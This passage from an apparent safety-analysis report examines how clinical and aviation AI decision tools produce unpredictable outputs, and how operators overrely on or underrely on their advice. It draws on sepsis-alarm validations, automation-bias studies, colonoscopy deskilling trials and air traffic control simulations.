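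Definitions also change over the years. IMDRF (2026) reports that it received 380 change requests for a single annual update and accepted 128. A hospital that changes its definition of overreliance should also recode its older scenarios, because otherwise a rise in the total may reflect only the new wording.

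## Unpredictable outputs

A tool's advice can surprise users for different reasons. The case may lie outside the tool's operating envelope, or a trivial change in a reading may have changed the advice greatly. The tool may also give different answers to the same question on different days, give an answer without enough information to support it, or behave differently after an update. Analysts need a separate test for each of these problems because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. The examples in the table are illustrative.

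| Mechanism | Example | Test | Figure it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input outside the operating envelope | The AI Clinician suggests a dose for a patient admitted for planned surgery | Run records of patients just inside and just outside each limit | Share of unacceptable suggestions near the limit, next to the share for typical patients |
| Small change in input, large change in output | Blood pressure falls by one point and the suggested vasopressor dose triples | Change each reading by no more than its measurement error | Share of cases in which the suggestion moves by two or more dose bands |
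| Different answers to the same question | From the same log, an assistant tells the day shift to stop a pump and the night shift to leave it running | Submit each case ten times | Share of cases in which the runs disagree |
| Confident wrong answer | A plant's manuals give no pressure limit for a valve, but the assistant supplies one | Ask questions that the tool's sources cannot answer | Share of these questions that get a definite answer |
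| Changed behaviour after an update | The new version leaves out a warning that the old one gave | Run the same cases through both versions | Share of previously acceptable answers that are now unacceptable |

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 3% of cases. If the errors are random, every patient runs the same small risk. If they all occur in patients with kidney failure, the tool may be useless for that group and excellent for everyone else. A doctor who sees one bad suggestion a month cannot tell which pattern the errors follow, so either will seem unpredictable.

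Repeated runs help to separate random errors from errors that recur on the same cases. Suppose that 97% of single answers are right and the team runs each case four times. If every run has an independent 3% chance of an error, the tool will be right all four times in 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of cases. If the errors always occur on the same cases, it will be right all four times in 97% of cases. A real result will usually fall between these two figures.

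The team needs to know the right answers, because a tool that gives the same wrong answer four times looks reliable. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models interpret images, originally covered eight models. All eight failed in all three runs on 461 of its 2,876 items (16%), so neither asking again nor switching to another of the eight would have produced a right answer on those items.

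### Edges, small changes and repeated questions

Some limits of the operating envelope are easy to test because they are written down. The bedside study of the AI Clinician was to enrol patients within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, so a team could compare hours 20 to 24 with hours 24 to 28. Unwritten limits are harder to test, such as the one Sivaraman and colleagues found for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator when a case approaches the edge of the envelope, or designing for a wider range of conditions than the team expects. But they concede that a tool may have difficulty detecting the edge, and that there is no settled way yet to validate an envelope.

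For a language model, a small change may be a change of wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests models on financial choices and varies details that should not matter, such as the phrasing, the order of the options and whether the model picks from a list or writes freely. It also makes larger changes, such as to the size of the payoff. A hospital should include both kinds of change in its tests, checking that the advice stays the same when the laboratory results are reordered and changes when blood pressure falls by 20 points. Testing only the first kind would miss a useless tool that always suggested the same dose.

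One remedy for instability is hysteresis, where the tool changes its advice only once a reading has moved clearly past the boundary. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the instability with a light that turns green above 50% and red below it, and so flickers when the value hovers around 50%. But in a sepsis tool, hysteresis would also delay the response to a real change.

The AI Clinician always suggests the same dose for the same readings, because it looks the dose up. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98%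 of the time. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

All five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem to have been capable but inconsistent. The gap was much wider for some other models, one of which had a consistency score of 18.6%. Operators judge a tool partly by how it handled similar cases before, and the consistency score is more informative for that purpose than the single-try score.

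Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. A hospital that wants a language model to read photographs of monitors should therefore test that task separately.

### Confident wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates from October 2026: 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra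 at 59%.

These percentages are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of the whole test. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, answered 79% correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it was wrong on about 12%. Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but would mislead an operator more than twice as often on questions like these. A plant with good manuals and time to consult them might prefer Carbon, which more often responds that it does not know.

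Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different measurements. OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Neither figure is comparable with Artificial Analysis's 50%, and buyers need to know the denominator of each rate before comparing any two.

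The AI Clinician cannot output "no recommendation", so the doctor sees a definite dose even when the tool lacks the information needed to recommend a good one.

### After an update

An update can raise a tool's average score and still make it worse at something its users depend on. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the firm's overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. If a hospital used such a model to summarise patients' notes, the overall score would not reveal this problem.

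Analysts should compare the old and new versions of a tool case by case. Suppose the old version gives acceptable advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 920. The update may have fixed 60 cases and broken 40. Those 40 deserve the most attention, because staff have learned to rely on the tool there.

Small differences in results between versions of a tool may be noise. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared two ways of instructing a model three times, using the same 280 questions. The difference was 1.8 percentage points in one run, 0.4 in another and zero in the third. A team can estimate the noise by running the old version twice on the same questions and counting how many answers change.

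The same researchers asked the model's provider for minimal reasoning, but the model kept reasoning. A hospital that rents a model over the internet cannot be sure it is getting the settings it asked for, so it should repeat its tests periodically, even if nobody has announced an update.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

For years, many users of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool, did not know about its flaws. In one independent check, it caught only a third of sepsis cases. Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, but a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan found 0.63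 (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a review by the hospital group Northwell Health. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The model used fixed weights, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, so its scores were not random, but a doctor at a cancer centre had no easy way to know that the alarm performed worse there.

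In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time independent results broadly supported the company's figures. The new alarms were already in use during the study and may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for sepsis. This could have made the model look more accurate than it was, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change.

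The second version of the sepsis alarm still varies from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss more patients. At settings that catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The study also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. They made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the proportion of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. A hazard analyst would treat these patients as outside the model's operating envelope, where the absence of an alarm is not evidence of whether a patient has sepsis.

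By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

### What general benchmarks leave out

A hospital can use general benchmarks to rule out weak models, but it can learn little from them about how often a tool will fail on a particular ward. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the error rates they found do not represent routine use. They also tested models on single questions without outside tools, whereas a hospital product adds its own instructions, patient records and search functions, any of which can change the answers.

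An overall score can also hide a weakness in the skill an operation needs. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra scored below a weaker model on colour perception, and no model scored above 27.5% on counting. Strong performance on one test may not carry over to another. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model in that exam, but the same model guesses on 59% of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

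A test that resembles the job can reveal problems that a general score misses. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put two programs through simulator exams adapted from those for trainee controllers at NATS, the British air traffic service. The programs directed the simulated aircraft themselves instead of advising a controller. Neither let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, so a count of such losses of separation would have shown no problem. But the instructors rated both unsatisfactory for safety, because some of the programs' instructions did not guarantee separation if a pilot responded slowly or the wind changed. The developers of one program then revised it, and it passed in planning, controlling and coordination but still failed on safety.

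A hospital could do something similar by having experienced doctors grade the AI Clinician's suggestions on cases from their own unit.

### The tool or the operator's knowledge

One of the air traffic programs, Falcon, searches for the most efficient routes. The other, Hawk, follows rules drawn partly from interviews with experts. Instructors found Hawk's methods easier to recognise and Falcon's solutions further from the techniques they teach. If Falcon's routes appeared as advice on a screen, they might surprise a controller even when they were good, but a controller who had worked with the program for a year might expect them. Unpredictability therefore depends on the operator as well as the tool, and it can fall as the operator gains experience, even if the software stays the same.

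When a language model's answers vary randomly, a doctor can't learn from experience which answer it will give this time, so the developers have to deal with the variation. They could run the model several times and show the doctor when the answers disagree. They could also force the model to repeat its first answer, but if that answer is wrong, the error becomes systematic and repeated runs will no longer reveal it.

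When an error is systematic, telling staff about it may be enough to manage the risk. If a hospital tells its cancer ward that the sepsis alarm performs poorly there, staff can examine those patients more often. The AI Clinician's sudden jumps in recommended dose are harder to classify. They follow fixed rules, so anyone with a computer and the full table of 750 states could predict every one, but a doctor with a minute or two to decide cannot. If the hospital treated the jumps as a gap in the doctor's knowledge, it would pay for training that could not work.

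A team can settle such cases by adapting the coders' test for unpredictable output. The team explains the flaw to the doctors, then asks them to predict which patients it will affect. If their predictions are mostly right, a briefing or an on-screen note may be enough; otherwise, the developers should change the tool. The team should repeat the test after each update, because doctors who know the old version's flaws may expect them in the wrong patients.

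## Overreliance on the tool's advice

Telling staff about a flaw helps only if they act on what they know. A doctor may know that the AI Clinician does not account for visible swelling and still follow its advice to give a swollen patient more fluid. This is overreliance, because the doctor could have noticed that the advice was wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, separate from trust. A tired doctor can distrust a tool and follow it anyway to save time, so a questionnaire about trust will not measure overreliance.

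An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

### Measuring reliance

To identify an error of commission, an analyst needs to know what the operator would have done alone, what the tool advised, what the operator finally did and which decision was correct. Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded all four in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language-model assistant's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The table sorts the 736 decisions; some of the counts are calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

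| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions; physician adopted the right answer in 110 (64%) | 44 decisions |
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions | 48 decisions; physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%) |

In 48 of the 736 decisions, physicians started with the right answer and the tool was wrong. They abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 (35%), or 2.3% of all decisions. The 35% describes how physicians respond to wrong advice, while the 2.3% also depends on how often this tool gives it.

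Published rates of overreliance differ widely depending on whether they are calculated over all cases or only those where overreliance was possible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which wrong AI advice led to harmful changes in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate among readings where overreliance was possible is at least 10%.

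For doses, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, the tool suggests 0.30 and the doctor settles on 0.20, the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight measures how far the doctor moved toward the tool's suggestion, but not whether the move was a mistake, since 0.20 may have been the best dose. It is undefined if the doctor and the tool agree from the start.

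### Missing what the tool does not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested errors of omission on ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The mammograms included 14 cancers that the product had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it.

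The readers were better at dealing with false marks. On 14 cases where the AI had flagged something harmless, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers when the readers had AI support. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attribute this to "reduced search effort". The study was small, and nearly half the cases contained an AI error, a far higher share than a screening clinic would see.

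Such tools can improve detection through the same mechanism. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found more cancers with AI support while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient, but it could lead them to miss a cancer outside those areas.

*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical tools, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alarm as reassurance. Some reassurance is reasonable, but how much depends on the tool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool raises false alarms for 90 of the other 900. If it catches 90 of the 100 sepsis cases, about 1% of the patients without an alarm have sepsis. If it catches only 33, as in the independent check of Epic's first model, about 8% do. A nurse who has the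 second tool but assumes it performs like the first would underestimate the risk to patients without an alarm about sixfold.

False statements can be as hard to catch as omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and about the same share of the omissions.

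### Why people follow wrong advice

People learn to trust a tool that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate version of the AI Clinician could therefore make fewer bad suggestions while doctors catch a smaller share of them.

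People may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. On a hospital ward, that work may mean walking to a patient's bedside while other patients wait.

Time pressure may make the errors larger without making them more common. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The team counted how often wrong advice moved a specialist from the correct side to the wrong side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates under each condition, but the final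 estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 38 such errors, the comparison is weak. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the errors may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

Another possible mechanism is anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees influences their judgment. If anchoring is the main problem, doctors should choose a dose before they see the tool's suggestion, as in the workflow that Jia and colleagues designed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its answer first. A study by Pesapane and colleagues found almost no difference, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, but it included only six breast radiologists, too few to settle the question. The researchers secretly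 altered 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading and in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

### The intensive-care simulation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested advice on sepsis treatment under more realistic conditions. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and set doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After seeing a recommendation for each patient, the doctor could revise the doses and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, which gave 228 trials,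 76 of them with unsafe advice.

Doctors stopped the unsafe advice in 83% of trials and the safe advice in 29%. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion also count. In about six of the 76 trials with unsafe advice, the doctor neither stopped the advice nor asked for help. A request for a senior opinion stops unsafe advice only if a senior colleague is available and sees the problem, and senior doctors in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations.

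Junior doctors stopped 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. They asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, so the safety of their decisions depends more on having someone to ask.

A doctor could also refuse to let the machine give an unsafe dose but still move their own prescription towards it. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards a recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who shifted their prescriptions most tended to be those who asked for help.

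The team obtained usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice, averaging 960 fixations compared with 700 after safe advice. But they did not look more at the explanations on that screen, such as which patient data had most influenced the recommendation. They also did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. This casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard, although some doctors may have recognised an extreme dose at a glance and needed no explanation.

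Explanations worked better in the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues. When the AI's advice came first, radiologists followed altered advice 36% of the time without heatmaps and 18% of the time with heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. A heatmap gives the radiologist a particular place to check, which a list of influential blood results may not. However, the radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

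In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had at first stopped.

Most of the simulation's limits probably made the doctors look more careful than they would be at work. They had no time pressure, and the question about stopping the advice prompted them to look for danger. The researchers invented the recommendations and made the unsafe ones extreme, which they acknowledge may have raised the stopping rate. They also told the doctors that the tool had not yet been tested prospectively. Each doctor made one decision per patient and had not received months of good advice, which could have built a habit of accepting it. A hospital should therefore expect to miss more than 17% of unsafe suggestions, especially when the error is moderate. The study also did not measure how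 often a real tool would make such errors.

### Whether experience and training protect people

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 20 radiology residents were given 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong. The ten early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. The ten advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%).

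Some of the drop among the early-stage residents may reflect a gap in preparedness rather than overreliance. Even with sound estimates, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right diagnostic category, so many of them may have been unable to tell when an estimate was wrong.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a similar pattern with false alarms that the software actually produced. In readings without AI, three inexperienced radiologists were certain 63% of the time that a harmless blood vessel had no aneurysm. They were certain only 23% of the time when the software had marked the vessel as a possible aneurysm. Three very experienced radiologists were certain 63% of the time both with and without AI.

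Experience helped less in two other studies. The most experienced radiologists in Pesapane's study followed altered advice in 30% of the cases where it came first, compared with 42% for the least experienced. That advice was altered by only one category, whereas the wrong estimates in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had long careers, but their sensitivity fell by 32 points. Experts may be good at rejecting obvious errors but much less able to catch subtle errors or missing warnings, though the studies used different tasks and very few people.

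General training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians offered ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered error-free advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which those who also saw accuracy cues and a traffic-light rating scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

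The military evidence is more encouraging but indirect. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to overreliance than comparable members of the public who did the same task. The academy teaches cadets about AI, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers concede that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

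### Incident records and acceptance rates

Overreliance is hard to identify from incident reports. They usually record what the operator did and what happened next, but rarely what the operator would have done without the tool or whether there was time to check its advice. Errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the tool gave no alert, are even harder to find because alert logs only include alerts that sounded.

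Researchers have to infer overreliance after the fact. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 records from a public database of AI incidents and counted a case only when all three agreed. Their definition covers reliance without adequate checking, whether or not a check would have revealed the error.

Researchers can disagree about whether even a famous accident involved too much trust in a tool or too little. Cruz and colleagues attribute the USS *Vincennes* disaster to overconfidence in a combat system, but Kahn and colleagues report that the system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected its output.

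A high acceptance rate does not prove overreliance. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions on each of two wards, and 50 on each are bad. Doctors on one ward reject exactly the 50 bad suggestions. Doctors on the other accept all 50 bad suggestions and reject 50 good ones. Both wards accept 95% of the tool's suggestions.

Agreement with wrong advice is better evidence of overreliance, but people also make the same mistakes as the tool without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this with 13 family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where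 the advice was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. At most about 17 percentage points could be due to the advice, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Counting every match as overreliance would have overstated the effect more than threefold.

Operators may also follow advice they do not believe. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding, even if they doubted it. Such compliance would look the same as misplaced trust in the records.

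### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error, called underreliance or algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice without a good reason. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians first answered wrongly in 171 decisions where the tool was right, and in 61 of these they kept their answer or changed to another wrong one. Overreliance turned only 17 correct answers into wrong ones. These counts don't measure severity, and a missed melanoma matters more than a poorly chosen cream.

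The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped in the intensive-care simulation are harder to judge because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, and some of the doctors may have had sound reasons. But if a patient's blood pressure is falling and the tool rightly suggests a vasopressor, a doctor who dismisses it delays treatment.

Scepticism about AI advice can both prevent and cause errors in the same group of people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if it came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly found. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse.

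Simply telling doctors to distrust the tool could therefore do harm. Suppose a warning had raised resistance to wrong advice in the dermatology study from 65% to 80%, but lowered adoption of right advice from 64% to 50%. Doctors would have kept about seven more right answers but made about 24 fewer corrections. The warning would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were, on average, more than three times as harmful as the ones it caused.

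## Operator preparedness

A doctor who doubts the AI Clinician's suggestion still needs to know what dose to give instead and have the time and authority to give it. The table divides this preparedness into four parts that an analyst can check on a ward.

| Part | How to check it | How it fails over time |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the tool is weak | Ask staff to predict which patients the tool will get wrong | An update changes the weak spots; experienced staff leave |
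| Doing the task without the tool | Give staff simulated patients and no advice | Staff set fewer doses themselves; newcomers never learn to |
| Time and authority to refuse advice | Watch a busy shift; ask who last overruled the tool and what happened | Managers cut staff because the tool saves work; colleagues start to expect a reason for every refusal |
| Having practised an outage | Count the people on tonight's rota who have done a drill | Trained staff move on; the drill no longer matches the software |

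### Learning where a tool is weak

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how British air traffic controllers learn when to trust their tools. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held long discussions with 12 controllers and with college instructors. Some of the tools warn when two aircraft may come too close. One controller said at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were not real, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another considered a tool "spot on" 90% of the time and was cautious only in situations where it had misled them before.

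Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns "trust contours", because a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others and keeps adjusting that trust. Controllers learn from their own experience and from colleagues on their watch, the group that shares their shifts. Watches use the same equipment differently, so what a controller knows about a tool depends partly on who they work with. A temporary doctor on a hospital ward would start with none of this knowledge.

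Doctors may also find it harder than controllers to learn from experience. A controller can often see within minutes whether two aircraft were really converging, but a doctor whose patient dies two days after a poor fluid dose may never find out whether the dose contributed to the death. A hospital would therefore have to collect the AI Clinician's bad suggestions and review them with staff. Procter and Rouncefield recorded how controllers work and what they say about their tools, but did not test whether those controllers trusted the right warnings.

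People who are new to a tool can do badly when it is wrong. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. Everyone saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both or neither.

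When the estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Nurses without AI had handled the same cases easily. Adding the notes to the estimate made no significant difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that this was true even when the highlighted data did not support the estimate.

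These percentages describe the extremes, so the net effect of such a tool would depend on how often it misleads. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right estimates from wrong ones. The university's conclusion that brief training is not enough is plausible, but the experiment varied the display, not the training. With only ten cases, participants also had little chance to learn how the tool behaves.

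### Doing the task without the tool

The best-known evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After its introduction, the detector switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those done without the detector in the three months after.

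The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the detector was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

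There are several reasons to doubt that reading:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the gap from their waiting lists, so the patients may have been different.
- The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.
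- The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand fell furthest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.
- On AI days, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found unaided before. This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the absence of the tool was lowering detection.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise part of a task less when a tool does it reliably, and attend to other things. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues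 describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using an AI detector. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the detector, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% afterwards, but the improvement from before to after was not clear once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

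The trial is not a straightforward replication. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after removing the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss might therefore be temporary. They cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, but doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time.

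The Polish study's design is more relevant to a hospital worried about outages, because a records system fails while staff are using the tool every day. Neither study covers junior doctors who have never learned to work without the tool. The evidence justifies measuring doctors' skills, though not assuming that the AI Clinician would erode them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. A hospital could measure how long doctors take to start a vasopressor for a simulated patient, and have senior colleagues grade the dose because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis.

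### How a role shifts unnoticed

An operator's role can change while the job description stays the same. HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, developed prototype AI assistants for aviation, including one that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) describe this assistant in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. It puts a number on each aircraft's electronic strip on the tower controller's screen and recalculates the numbers if an approaching aircraft speeds up.

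The controller remains in charge but now checks an order that keeps changing instead of working one out. In an early trial, some participants missed the arrows that mark a change. The team also considered what would happen if the assistant lost its connection to the screen. The old numbers would stay on the screen, and the controller would not know that the order had changed. A controller who no longer works out the order independently would have nothing to compare them with.

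Handovers pose a similar problem, because the incoming controller must grasp the order at once, even if it is changing. Kirwan and colleagues therefore want the handover checklist to include a short briefing on the assistant. Their review team includes designers, AI developers, a human-factors specialist and working controllers or pilots. It can also track whether users feel their role or motivation is changing.

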